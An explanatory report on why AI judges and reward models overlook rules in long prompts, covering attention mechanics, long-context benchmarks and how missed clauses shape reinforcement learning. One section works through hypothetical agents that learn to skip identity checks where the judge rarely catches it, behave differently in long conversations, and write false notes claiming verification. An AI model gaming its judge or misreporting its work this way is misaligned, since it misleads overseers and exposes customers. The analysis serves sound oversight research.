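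Chroma also cites AbsenceBench, which tests whether a model can recognise that a piece of text is missing. Performance on this test also falls as the input gets longer. Judges face a similar task, because many rules require an agent to do something, such as asking for confirmation, and the only sign of a violation is that the step is missing from the record.

### Causes inside the model

Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and update it in a series of layers. In every layer, a calculation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each one. It gives each available token a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. Each layer runs many of these calculations, called heads, in parallel. Researchers have proposed several ways this design, or the training that follows,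 could make a model favour some positions and do worse on long inputs.

Most current language models use causal masking, which means that a token can take information only from itself and earlier tokens. Earlier tokens can therefore influence more of the text than later ones can. Over several layers, this favours the beginning of the text.

If each of three tokens gives equal weight to itself and every token before it, the third token is an equal mixture of all three after one layer. Half of the second token's content now comes from the first, so after a second layer the third token gets 61% of its content from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself. After a third layer, the first token's share is 79%. Real models do not use equal weights, and each layer also carries forward the token's existing content, so the bias toward early tokens is weaker in practice.

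Causal masking also makes the order of a judge's prompt matter. If the policy comes before the transcript, the model processes the rules without access to the transcript, then processes the transcript with access to the rules. Similarly, Liu and colleagues placed their question before the data as well as after it so that the model could take the question into account as it processed each item.

**Position encoding.** Models need a way to represent word order. MPT-30B-Instruct uses ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from the logit in proportion to the distance between two tokens. If a head subtracts 0.004 per token, a relevant token 1,000 places back loses 4 from its logit, which makes its weight about 55 times smaller than that of an equally relevant token nearby. Other heads have larger or smaller penalties. Many models, including Llama and Mistral, instead use rotary encoding, which rotates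 the numbers for each token by an angle that depends on its position. This also makes the logits depend on distance, and they tend to weaken as the distance grows.

Causal masking thus favours text at the start of the input, and position encoding favours text at the end. Neither does much to favour text in the middle, so a plot of how much the model uses text at each position would be U-shaped.

Models are trained on fewer long texts than short ones. MPT-30B-Instruct trained first on 1 trillion tokens in sequences of 2,048, and then on 50 billion tokens in sequences of 8,192. Less than 5% of its training text was in sequences long enough for it to learn to relate tokens more than 2,048 apart. Even in long sequences, the nearest words are usually the most useful for predicting the next one, so training puts less pressure on a model to use distant text.

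Several results fit this explanation. In tests by Liu and colleagues, encoder-decoder models, which process the input without causal masking, performed fairly steadily across positions on inputs no longer than those they were trained on. On longer inputs, their performance also followed a U-shaped curve. Models with no instruction tuning showed the same curve, so it does not come only from chat data that puts the instructions at the top.

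Veseli and colleagues found that the pattern changed when the input filled about half the context window, even though the models' windows differed greatly in size. A penalty based only on distance in tokens would not produce this by itself, so the lengths each model was trained on probably matter. Du and colleagues likewise link the losses in their masked test to a positional bias that models acquire in training.

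**Dilution.** Softmax weights have to add up to 1, so each extra token takes a little weight from the others. In a simplified case, one relevant token has a logit that is m higher than the logits of the n − 1 other tokens, which are all equal. Its weight is:

e^m / (e^m + n − 1)

With m = 8, e^m is about 2,981. In an input of 4,000 tokens, the relevant token gets 2,981 / (2,981 + 3,999) of the weight, or about 0.43. With 128,000 tokens and the same m, it gets about 0.02. To keep the token's weight at 0.43, the model would need an m of about 11.5.

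A model can do this, or manage without it, in several ways. Some heads may learn to separate relevant text more sharply. A head with m = 12 gives the relevant token a weight of 0.56 even among 128,000 tokens, and one such head may be enough. A weight of 0.02 can also be enough if the contributions of the irrelevant tokens largely cancel out. Later layers can then take the information from a token that has already picked it up, without searching the whole input again. A model that reasons in writing before answering can also copy the relevant passage to the end of the text, near where it writes its answer.

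The formula therefore predicts a whole model's performance poorly. It also does not explain Chroma's finding that distractors did more harm in longer inputs. In the formula, adding four distractors, each with a logit of 7, reduces the relevant token's weight from 0.43 to 0.26 in the short input but hardly changes it in the long one.

The controls used by Du and colleagues help separate the effects of distance and dilution. Masking removes the filler from the softmax, which prevents dilution, but the evidence is still far from the question. Placing the evidence next to the question, after 30,000 spaces, keeps the distance short, but the spaces still take up attention weight. Accuracy fell in both cases, which suggests that distance and dilution can each reduce it, at least in small models.

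### Where recent models stand

The best models of 2026 can almost always find a requested passage in a long text. MRCR tests this with a long conversation that contains several similar requests, and the model has to return the answer to a particular one, such as the third. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that on the version with eight similar requests, the model scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of up to 1 million.

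Models still lose accuracy when they have to follow connections through a long input. GraphWalks, another test, gives a model a long list of one-way links between randomly named points. In the "parents" task, the model finds every point that links directly to a given one. In the breadth-first search (BFS) task, it starts at one point and follows links outwards for several steps. The scores are F1 scores, which fall when the model misses correct points or adds wrong ones.

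The GraphWalks scores below come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), and the website Agentpedia summarises them.

| Test | Length of input | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight items | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol: 91.5% | GPT-6 Astra: 100% |
| MRCR, eight items | 512,000 to 1 million | GPT-5.6 Sol: 73.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 96.3% |
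| GraphWalks, parents | 1 million | Claude Opus 4.8: 83.3 | Claude Mythos 5: 97.5 |
| GraphWalks, BFS | 256,000 | Claude Opus 4.8: 85.9 | Claude Mythos 5: 91.1 |
| GraphWalks, BFS | 1 million | Claude Opus 4.8: 68.1 | Claude Mythos 5: 79.4 |

Mythos 5 loses 11.7 points on the BFS task between the two lengths. This drop doesn't measure the effect of length alone because, as Chroma notes about GraphWalks, a longer input also contains a larger network, which makes the search itself harder. Similarly, a longer agent record is harder to judge because it contains both more text and more actions that could break a rule.

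Progress on this task has been fast. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online digest of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, gives BFS scores for inputs of 256,000 to 1 million tokens: 21.4% for GPT-5.4, 38.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.0% for Mythos Preview. According to the digest's *Section 6*, Mythos Preview scored 97.7% on the parents task over the same range, so the earlier model was also better at looking up links than at following them. The scores for Mythos 5 may come from a different selection of problems, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

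GPT-6 Astra shows a similar gap between finding text and reasoning about it. Opper's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from a company that offers access to many models, lists an independent score of 81% for long-context reasoning. Determining how many of the errors come from length would require a score for the same questions on short inputs.

The main independent rankings provide less evidence of how newer models handle long inputs. Claude Fable 5.2 accepts up to 1 million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, which also lists the nine tests behind the company's general index. None of the nine is a separate test of long context, so the index's ranking of Fable 5.2 above GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 doesn't show how much the performance of any of them drops on long inputs.

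A newer model can also give less complete answers. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a question-answering test for coding agents because it omitted key facts more often. That result does not isolate the effect of length, but it is a reason to retest a judge after changing its underlying model.

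High retrieval scores also don't measure whether a model can work out for itself what to look for, as every judge must. In MRCR, the request identifies the passage the model should return, but a judge with the whole Model Spec in its prompt isn't told which rules the behaviour has broken, if any.

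## How accurately judges and reward models work with long material

Since 2025, researchers have also tested judges themselves on long inputs, using responses whose relative quality they already know. Many judges get worse as the input grows, but some of the best barely change. Some of the lowest scores come from judges that gave no usable answer.

Some of these tests ask the judge to check a fairly short response against a long document or conversation, called the context. Others ask it to assess a response that itself runs to thousands of tokens. A judge that does well on one kind of test may not do well on the other. The first kind is more relevant to a judge with the whole Model Spec in its prompt, and the second to a judge reading an agent's log.

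### Short responses to long documents

In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built Long-RewardBench, a set of 1,900 cases with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, covering seven kinds of task, including document questions, citation, code and safety. They took questions with known answers from existing long-document tests, had various models respond, and ranked the responses automatically. For summaries, they used ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording overlaps with a reference summary.

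Half of the pairs contain two responses from the same model. The researchers made one response worse by altering the model's input, for example by adding 4,000 to 8,000 tokens of distracting text or removing 4,000 to 32,000 tokens of the context. In some pairs, the judge therefore has to identify which response was written without part of the context.

In 1,000 of the cases, the judge picks the better of two responses and explains its choice. In the other 900, it ranks two, three or four responses.

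Tang and colleagues first ran a smaller experiment with four models on two tasks: questions about a single document, and reasoning over artificial long texts. Each of seven length bands had 150 cases. With less than 1,000 tokens of context, the best model, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, got nearly 100% of the document questions right. At 4,000 tokens, all four models scored below 50%, which is worse than guessing. None recovered consistently at greater lengths, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning task at 128,000 tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters did about as well as those with 70 billion.

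The researchers found two common patterns in the failures. In the first, the judge ignored the required answer format or gave a verdict unrelated to the context. In the second, the explanation contradicted the verdict, as when a judge explains why response A is better and then chooses B. A judge that does this has found and understood at least part of the relevant text but fails when giving its verdict.

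### Scores below chance

A judge that understood nothing and chose at random would still get half the pairs right. A score far below 50% therefore needs another explanation, and Tang and colleagues attribute such scores to badly formatted answers. These count as errors, so the score combines two things:

score = share of answers in a valid format × accuracy of those answers

If invalid answers count as wrong, a judge that gives valid answers 60% of the time and gets 75% of those right scores 45%. On two-way choices, that is below the 50% expected from guessing, even though the judge's valid answers are much more accurate than guesses. A score of 0% on 150 two-way choices almost certainly means that the judge gave hardly any valid answers.

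*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested Selene-1-Mini, one of the four models in the smaller experiment, in two ways. When the model had to rate responses one at a time, 71.2% of its answers were invalid and its own score was 25.6%. When it had to pick the best of several responses, 7.9% were invalid and its score was 57.3%.

Another judge, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, gave invalid answers about 70% of the time with both methods. On Long-RewardBench, it got 49% to 60% of the pairs right, depending on the task, but almost none of the rankings. Its developers had trained it to choose between two responses, and it probably couldn't produce a ranking in the required form.

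Other low scores result from a short context window. Gemma-2-27B scored 44.0% on pairs with 4,000 tokens of context, 13.6% at 8,000, and zero at every greater length. Its window is about 8,000 tokens, so the zeros don't measure how well it would judge a long document if the document fit in its window.

The sharp drop at 4,000 tokens also didn't recur when Tang and colleagues tested pairs from all seven tasks. Nine of the twelve models they tested without further training scored above 50% at that length. Llama-3.3-70B, which had fallen below 50% in the smaller, two-task experiment, scored 74.9%. The drop therefore seems specific to those two tasks.

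The mix of tasks also changes with length, which makes scores at different lengths hard to compare. About a quarter of the benchmark's cases at 4,000 tokens concern safety, but none above 16,000 tokens do. Qwen2.5-72B scored 61.4% at 4,000 tokens and 80.8% at 128,000. Extra text is unlikely to have made judging easier, so the longest cases are probably easier for other reasons.

The ranking scores are even harder to interpret because the paper's definition of the score doesn't match its chance level, a problem the pairwise results don't have. The paper defines a judge's score as the share of responses the judge puts in the right position, which would average 25% for random rankings of four responses. But it gives the chance level as 4.2%, which is the probability of getting the whole order right at random. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 8.6% is either about a third of the chance level or about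 twice it, depending on which description is correct.

### Training judges on long input

Tang and colleagues then trained small models to judge long inputs. Even strong models judge very long inputs unreliably, so the researchers gave a strong model only the parts of each long document that mattered for the verdict, and recorded its verdict and explanation. Next, they put the irrelevant parts back and trained the small models on the full documents paired with those verdicts. This stage also taught the small models the answer format.

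The second stage dealt with explanations that contradict the verdict. Several existing reward models scored each response separately, and the researchers chose the verdict most of them agreed on. They then trained the model to prefer an explanation that supported this verdict over explanations that didn't. The two stages together used less than 4 billion tokens and took at most 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

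The table shows accuracy on pairs, averaged over six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Before training | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 30.7% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.4% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.5% | 61.0% |
| Selene-1-Mini (8B) | 56.5% | 63.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.1% on the same pairs, so the trained 8B models matched it. Qwen2.5-72B, with no special training, beat all four with 65.5%.

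Much of the improvement probably comes from the judges giving valid answers more often. Con-J's accuracy at 128,000 tokens rose from 0.8% to 73.9%, but at 4,000 tokens it was 65.4% both before and after training. Selene started above 50% and gained 7.4 points, which may be a better guide to how much the training improved judgment itself. Two scalar reward models, which output a number instead of a written verdict and so can't get the format wrong, gained only about 2 points from training on an adapted version of the data. Tang and colleagues suggest that these models were already accurate and needed more data, but the small gain is also consistent with much of the other judges' improvement coming from fixing their format.

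Training on long cases can reduce accuracy on short ones. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 78.1% on RewardBench, the standard test with short inputs. Con-J kept its RewardBench accuracy under the two-stage training, but lost considerable accuracy when the researchers instead extended its context window with existing methods.

### Newer judges on the same pairs

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, late 2026) tested 18 newer judges on 243 pairs from Long-RewardBench. Fourteen were decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. The other four were ordinary language models: GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. The table shows accuracy on the 216 pairs short enough for Kev-4B, a decision model with 4 billion parameters. Jev 1.14 is a stronger one.

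| Judge | 4K (59 pairs) | 8K (59) | 16K (48) | 32K (41) | 64K (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 83.1% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 80.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 84.7% | 84.7% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 55.6% |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 66.7% | 61.0% | 77.8% |
| Kev-4B | 78.0% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 44.4% |

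Subramanian describes GPT-5.6 as staying at about 81% across lengths. That figure is its average without reasoning, and its scores in individual length bands range from 72.9% to 88.9% with no downward trend. Some of the remaining errors may come from the benchmark, because its labels are based on automatic measures such as word overlap. A judge can therefore lose points for preferring a response that is better but worded differently.

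Kev-4B was about as accurate as the large models at 4,000 tokens but fell behind on longer inputs. Badly formatted answers can't explain this, because the model only returns probabilities. The drop from 46 to 35 correct pairs out of 59 is better evidence than the final score of 44.4%, which is four pairs out of nine and would have been 55.6% with one more correct answer.

Accuracy on short cases did not reliably predict accuracy on long ones. On JudgeBench, where responses average about 450 tokens, Opus 5.5 scored 94.7% and GPT-5.6 with reasoning scored 93.1%. On the full set of 243 long-context pairs, Opus scored 71.8% and GPT-5.6 scored 82.7%. The two tests also cover different subjects, so length may not be the only reason for the lower scores.

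The length bands are approximate. Kev-4B rejects inputs longer than 65,536 tokens, and it rejected 27 of the 243 pairs. Nine of those were in the 16K band and ten in the 32K band, so some pairs are apparently much longer than their labels indicate.

Two other decision models, d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1, scored 45.9% and 45.5% on the full set. Both have context windows of about 32,000 tokens, and Subramanian counted rejected inputs as errors. d1-ultra answered 151 of the 243 pairs and got 73.8% of those right. Microsoft Decision-1 got 70.4% of the pairs it answered right. Both models answered mainly the shorter pairs, so these figures may overstate their accuracy, but their low totals still came mostly from missing answers. Clef-flash scored 30.9% overall after its server rejected 72 pairs. It got only 43.9% of the rest right, so a larger context window would probably not have made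 it a useful judge.

Extra text doesn't make every judge less accurate. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that giving safety judges completely irrelevant information along with each prompt hardly changed most of their F1 scores. The experiment didn't vary length, so it doesn't establish that the same judges would cope with tens of thousands of extra tokens.

A judge can also fail with context for reasons unrelated to its length. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, tested 18 models on ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of responses that draw on supplied information. The best, OpenAI's o1, reached about 55% consistent accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge chooses the better response in both orders. Random choices would score 25%. The criteria are often conditional. For example, the judge may have to compare factual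 accuracy first, and completeness only if the responses are equally accurate. A judge that read everything could still apply these criteria in the wrong order, so a low score doesn't show whether the judge neglected text or judged it poorly.

### Long responses

When a response is long, the judge may have to assess its organisation, its consistency between sections and its coverage of the question. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, collected responses averaging 9,250 tokens for LongJudgeBench. The responses include research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, worked solutions and medical reviews. Human experts supplied the reference judgments.

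The researchers tested seven models, one of them both with and without reasoning. Each judged the responses with no help, with a rubric, with a reference such as an expert's answer, and with both a rubric and a reference. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, agreed with the experts 67.4% of the time, and the average agreement over all 32 combinations was 56.4%.

Longer responses were not consistently harder to judge in tests by Chen and colleagues, who sorted the responses in each of six datasets into four groups by length. Accuracy generally fell with length for scientific surveys, worked solutions and one set of research reports. In another set of reports, it peaked in the second-shortest group. It didn't fall for creative writing, where some judges did better on longer pieces, and it followed no clear pattern for medical reviews. Long and short responses differ in more than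 length, so even the three downward trends may have other causes.

Giving judges a rubric of written criteria improved their accuracy only on some material. On one set of research reports, a rubric raised average accuracy from 54.8% to 70.8%. On medical reviews and the content of scientific surveys, judges did worse with a rubric than without one. Judges given both a rubric and a reference were slightly less accurate on average than judges given only the reference (57.9% against 58.7%). Developers therefore can't assume that adding more of the relevant rules to a judge's prompt will improve its accuracy.

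One failure in the paper shows how length can mislead a judge. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens, but most of it covered general matters such as the syntax of simulation software, and only a few sentences addressed orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The same judge gave 8.85 to another response, which the human scored at 5.37, because it mistook one of Anthropic's streaming features for another. That response was also long, at about 14,000 tokens, but the same confusion could just as easily have occurred with a short one.

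Some prompts did not fit the judge's context window, especially when they combined responses, references and rubrics. The surveys average nearly 29,000 tokens each, so comparing the four on a topic takes about 115,000 tokens before any other text. Chen and colleagues counted both overflows and refusals to score as wrong answers. These failures were concentrated in a few combinations of model, setting and dataset, so they may distort some individual scores considerably.

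Huang and colleagues used somewhat shorter responses, about 3,000 tokens on average. In most categories, a judge or reward model has to pick the best of four responses, so guessing would score 25%. The highest score was 74.9%, from a scalar reward model with only 3 billion parameters. AI judges supplied most of the labels. GPT-4o wrote the criteria and scored the responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the resulting preferences. A judge that shares those models' preferences, including their mistakes, will score higher than it should. The researchers could verify answers by rule only for the mathematics problems.

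The same researchers ran a more controlled experiment on where errors occur. They generated responses of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and made two versions of each. One version contained a false statement or harmful content, planted at different positions across responses, and the other had a true or harmless passage of a similar kind at the same place. The versions were otherwise identical, so a judge could tell them apart only by noticing the planted passage.

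GPT-4o became less accurate as responses got longer. It missed more errors in the middle of a response than at the start or end. Liu and colleagues had found the same pattern for answers in a list of passages. Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model, was less sensitive to length but did best when the error was near the end. The researchers tested only one model of each kind, so the differences may be specific to these models rather than to their designs.

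Huang and colleagues suggest that scalar reward models favour late text because the two inputs in a training pair share a prompt and differ only after it. This would explain why these models attend more to the response than to the prompt. It less clearly explains why an error late in a response should be easier to catch than an early one, since both come after the prompt.

These benchmarks vary the document or the response and test whether a judge picks the better response overall. None of them measures how well a judge recalls individual clauses from a specification with hundreds of them, so a judge could do well on every benchmark and still overlook particular rules in a long policy.

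### High accuracy with text missing

A judge's accuracy can stay almost the same when it loses a large part of its input. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, trained a scalar reward model on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the better of two replies in a conversation. They then hid more and more of the conversation before the replies, starting from the beginning, but left the replies complete.

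| Share of the conversation hidden | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.88% |
| 90% | 68.48% |
| 97% | 61.84% |

The reward model could evidently make most of its choices from the replies and the last part of the conversation. A rude or evasive reply often looks worse than a helpful one, whatever came earlier in the conversation.

Dou and colleagues found that the passages that mattered for judging the replies clustered towards the end of the conversation, so hiding text from the beginning removed the least useful parts first. This doesn't mean that half of any prompt is dispensable, because the same procedure would remove the policy from a prompt that starts with one. The experiment also used a single 8B base model that was right only 72% of the time with the full text, so it may have made little use of the context anyway.

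An accuracy score also shows only the net change in correct verdicts. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, and hiding half the context makes 50 right verdicts wrong and 49 wrong verdicts right. Accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points, though 99 verdicts have changed. If the 50 new errors all involve the same clause, the judge may have stopped enforcing it, and the accuracy score would not show this.

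Dou and colleagues also found signs that the reward model failed to use important text even when none was missing. They edited key parts of some conversations so that a good reply no longer fitted, but the model still gave the reply a high score. In one example, the score rose slightly, from 2.87 to 2.95. A few hand-edited cases don't establish how often this happens. But a model that behaves this way would give the reply a similar score whether or not software had removed the key text, which makes a cut especially hard to notice.

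The researchers then changed the training so that the reward model gave more weight to the relevant parts of the context. Its average accuracy on four preference datasets it hadn't been trained on rose from 58.8% to 60.7%. Neglecting the context may therefore have made the model slightly less accurate, though the gain was small.

Truncating text during training can be just as hard to detect. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on pairs of responses with the ends cut off, then tested the models on RewardBench. The table shows the results for one training dataset, Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K.

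| Share of each response kept | Total | Chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.9% | 80.7% | 70.4% | 82.2% |
| 50% | 75.9% | 73.2% | 77.7% | 80.7% |
| 40% | 76.4% | 70.4% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| 33% | 70.0% | 58.7% | 70.6% | 81.6% |
| 25% | 69.9% | 59.8% | 74.5% | 80.3% |

The model trained on the first 40% of each response had the highest total score. Compared with the model trained on full responses, it scored 10 points lower on chat but almost 11 points higher on reasoning, so a developer who looked only at the total would miss the loss on chat.

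Results on other data were mixed. With a second dataset, keeping half of each response raised the total from 66.0% to 72.2%, mostly because of a large gain on reasoning. With a third, it fell slightly, from 73.9% to 73.3%. Qi and colleagues also repeated the test with responses written by people, to check whether the effect came from the way language models write. Keeping half of each response made little difference here too, with totals of 70.1% for full responses and 70.6% for halves.

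They conclude that the difference between a good and a bad response often appears early. In their example, two responses to the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger give opposite answers in the first sentence. That sentence is enough for a reward model to tell them apart, and the rest of each response may add noise.

The reward models in this study were small, with 2 billion parameters, and the researchers shortened only the responses, never a policy or the user's prompt. They warn that training on shortened data might improve benchmark scores while moving a model further from what people want. The evidence in an agent's record can also be in a different place than in a short answer. If the only violation comes near the end, like the forbidden refund in the 60-clause example, training a reward model on first halves would leave it out.

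## What training teaches when the judge misses a rule

A judge's wrong verdicts make evaluation results inaccurate, and in training they also change the model, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common. If the judge regularly misses violations of a rule, and breaking that rule makes a response look more helpful, the model can learn to break it.

### How much weight a clause has

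Suppose the reward for a response starts from h, its score for helpfulness. The judge then subtracts a penalty w_k for each clause k that it reports as violated. Let v_k be 1 if the response really violates clause k and 0 if it doesn't, and let r_k be the clause recall, the chance that the judge reports a real violation. Assume for now that the judge never raises a false alarm. A violation then costs w_k with probability r_k, and the expected reward, summed over all clauses, is:

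expected reward = h − Σ r_k w_k v_k

If the developer sets a penalty of w_k for violating clause k and the judge catches a fraction r_k of violations, each violation lowers the reward by r_k w_k on average. A clause with a penalty of 1 and a recall of 0.2 therefore has the same average effect as one with a penalty of 0.2 and perfect recall.

Suppose a customer-service agent must not open an account on a name alone, and the penalty for doing so is 1. Skipping the identity check saves the customer time, which adds 0.3 to the helpfulness score. The table shows the result at different levels of recall.

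| Clause recall | Average penalty | Net effect of skipping the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.3 |

When the judge's recall is 0.9, skipping the check lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.6. At a recall of 0.2, skipping it raises the expected reward by 0.1, so training favours the violation. This happens whenever recall is below 0.3, which is the gain from skipping the check divided by the penalty for being caught.

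An agent can still learn to follow a badly enforced clause in cases where breaking it would add little to helpfulness. If the judge's recall is 0.2, training discourages any violation that adds less than 0.2 to helpfulness. A developer who tests the agent with patient customers might see it check their identity every time, and not discover that it skips the check when a customer is in a hurry.

More training samples don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of how much skipping the check gains on average, and that gain is still positive. At a recall of 0.2, a violation gains 0.3 in 80% of cases and loses 0.7 in the other 20%, for an average gain of 0.1. The standard error is 0.04 after 100 violations and 0.004 after 10,000.

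Asking the judge several times about the same response may not help either. Averaging five verdicts leaves the expected penalty at 0.2. A majority vote lowers it, because if each call has an independent 20% chance of catching the violation, at least three of the five will catch it only about 6% of the time. Counting a violation whenever any of the five calls reports one would raise recall to 67% but also cause more false alarms. None of these methods helps if software has cut the clause from the prompt.

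The developer could also raise the penalty. With a penalty of 2 and a recall of 0.2, skipping the check lowers the expected reward by 0.1. But a larger penalty has no effect if recall is zero.

### What the formula leaves out

Real judges also raise false alarms. If the judge wrongly reports a violation of clause k in a share f_k of compliant responses, it penalizes some compliance too, and the clause's effective weight is (r_k − f_k) w_k. With a recall of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3, skipping the identity check gains 0.1 instead of losing the 0.2 shown in the table for the same recall. When the missing text is an exception, false alarms are the main effect. For example, if the judge never receives the exception that allows quoting abuse in order to report it, the model can learn to refuse people who need help with a report.

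The formula also uses one recall value for every violation of a clause, but truncation can make recall vary with conversation length. In the 60-clause example, the judge receives the whole policy with a 2,000-token transcript but loses clauses 1 to 30 with an 8,000-token one. Suppose the identity rule is clause 10 and the judge catches every violation when it has that clause. Skipping the check then lowers the agent's reward by 0.7 in short conversations and raises it by 0.3 in long ones. If both lengths are equally common, average recall is 0.5, and the table suggests that the agent will learn to comply. But the agent can learn to check identity in short conversations and skip the check in long ones, which tests with only short conversations would not reveal.

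Recall can also fall during training. Suppose the agent sometimes skips the check openly, which the judge catches 90% of the time, and sometimes writes a false note saying it has verified the customer, which the judge catches 10% of the time. If both are equally common at first, recall is 0.5. Open skipping loses 0.6 on average and the false note gains 0.2, so training replaces open skipping with false notes and recall drops towards 0.1. A developer who measured recall only before training would overestimate it.

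Penalties also don't always add up independently, because one rule can override another. OpenAI gives every policy in its Model Spec an authority level, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. A judge that never received the higher rule may apply the lower one and penalise correct behaviour, for example by marking down a required refusal as unhelpful. This risk is probably lower for widely shared norms, such as not helping someone make a bomb, than for one airline's baggage allowance, because a judge is likely to have learned the norms but not the allowance in its own training.

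### Choosing between two responses

In RLAIF the judge often compares two responses instead of subtracting penalties. Suppose response A violates a clause and response B doesn't. If the judge catches the violation, with probability r, it picks B. Otherwise other features decide, such as length or tone, and it picks A with probability q. The share of labels that favour the violation is:

(1 − r) × q

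Suppose A is shorter and friendlier, so q is 0.7. At a recall of 0.9, 7% of the labels favour A. At a recall of 0.2, 56% do, and with the clause missing entirely, 70% do. If A had no such advantage and q were 0.5, a recall of 0.2 would leave 40% of the labels favouring A. Missing a clause therefore does the most damage when violations come with features that the judge likes.

In the usual design, a reward model trained on these labels learns to score response A higher than response B by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of labels that favour A. The response that breaks the rule therefore scores 0.24 higher than the other when 56% of the labels favour it, and 2.6 lower when 7% do. The model in training then receives these scores as its reward, with no record of which clause the judge missed.

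Comparisons also teach nothing about a clause when both responses break it, because the judge has to pick one and the label records only which one it picked.

### One principle at a time

The original version of constitutional training avoided long prompts. In *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 short principles about harmlessness and drew one at random for each comparison. The judge received a conversation, that principle and two responses labelled A and B. Under one principle, the judge had to pick the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the judge's probabilities for A and B as training targets for a reward model.

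They made 182,831 comparisons this way, or about 11,400 for each principle. People supplied another 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness.

Putting only one principle in the prompt limits any length effect, but it leaves out the other 15. (The prompt also included worked examples, each with its own randomly drawn principle.) If only one of the 16 forbids some behaviour, even a perfect judge applies that principle in one comparison out of 16, so its recall is about 0.06. With q at 0.7, 66% of the labels would favour the violation. Bai and colleagues mostly avoided this because many of their principles were similar and described harm in general terms. If 12 of the 16 would count against a response, recall is 0.75 and the share drops to about 18%.

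The method would work less well for a modern specification. Xie and colleagues counted 405 rules in the Model Spec. The same number of comparisons, spread over those rules, would give each rule about 450, and the rule would be irrelevant to most of those conversations.

Random selection has an advantage over truncation because it eventually uses every principle, while a cut at a fixed place removes the same clauses every time. Bai and colleagues found that the reward model's scores were more robust when they varied the principles than when they used a single principle for all labels.

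Models trained too much on this reward became overly harsh about harmful requests, or answered most of them with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage over-reactive and accusatory responses, and behaviour seemed to improve. This is about as close as the paper comes to showing the effect of a missing rule, because the reward favoured a habit that the original wording had not discouraged enough. The evidence is weak, since the researchers judged the improvement by reading responses rather than measuring it.

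The researchers also had the judge reason in writing before it chose. Its probabilities were then close to 0% or 100%, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% gave better results. The limit makes the reward model learn less from each label, whether the label is wrong or correct. If 56% of the labels favour a violation, the average target after the limit is 51%, so the reward model still learns to prefer the violation, but less strongly.

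### Rules chosen by category

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that gives the model more of the rules, but only those for the type of request it is handling. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. For each safety-related prompt, it inserts specification text tailored to the prompt's category, and the model writes out its reasoning about the rules before it answers. A reward model with access to the specification filters the results. OpenAI then removes the inserted text and trains the model on what remains, so it learns to recall the rules without having them in the prompt. Finally, the same reward model supplies part of the reward for reinforcement learning.

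Choosing text by category keeps the prompt short, but the right clause then has an effect only if it is selected and the model applies it. If the selected text contains the clause in 90% of cases, and the model applies it in 90% of those, it has an effect in only 81%. The misses would probably occur mostly in requests that belong to two categories, such as a question about medication from someone who may be planning self-harm. Using the same reward model to filter training examples and to score outputs in reinforcement learning can also compound an error. If the model fails to apply a clause, examples that violate it pass the filter, and reinforcement learning then rewards the same behaviour.

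Deliberative alignment does give a rule another way to influence the model. OpenAI points out that in Constitutional AI only the labels enter the training data, so a rule that didn't affect the labels has no effect on training. With deliberative alignment, the model may already have learned the rule from its own written reasoning. Later training with a judge that misses violations would then work against what the model has learned. OpenAI doesn't report a test of which influence is stronger.

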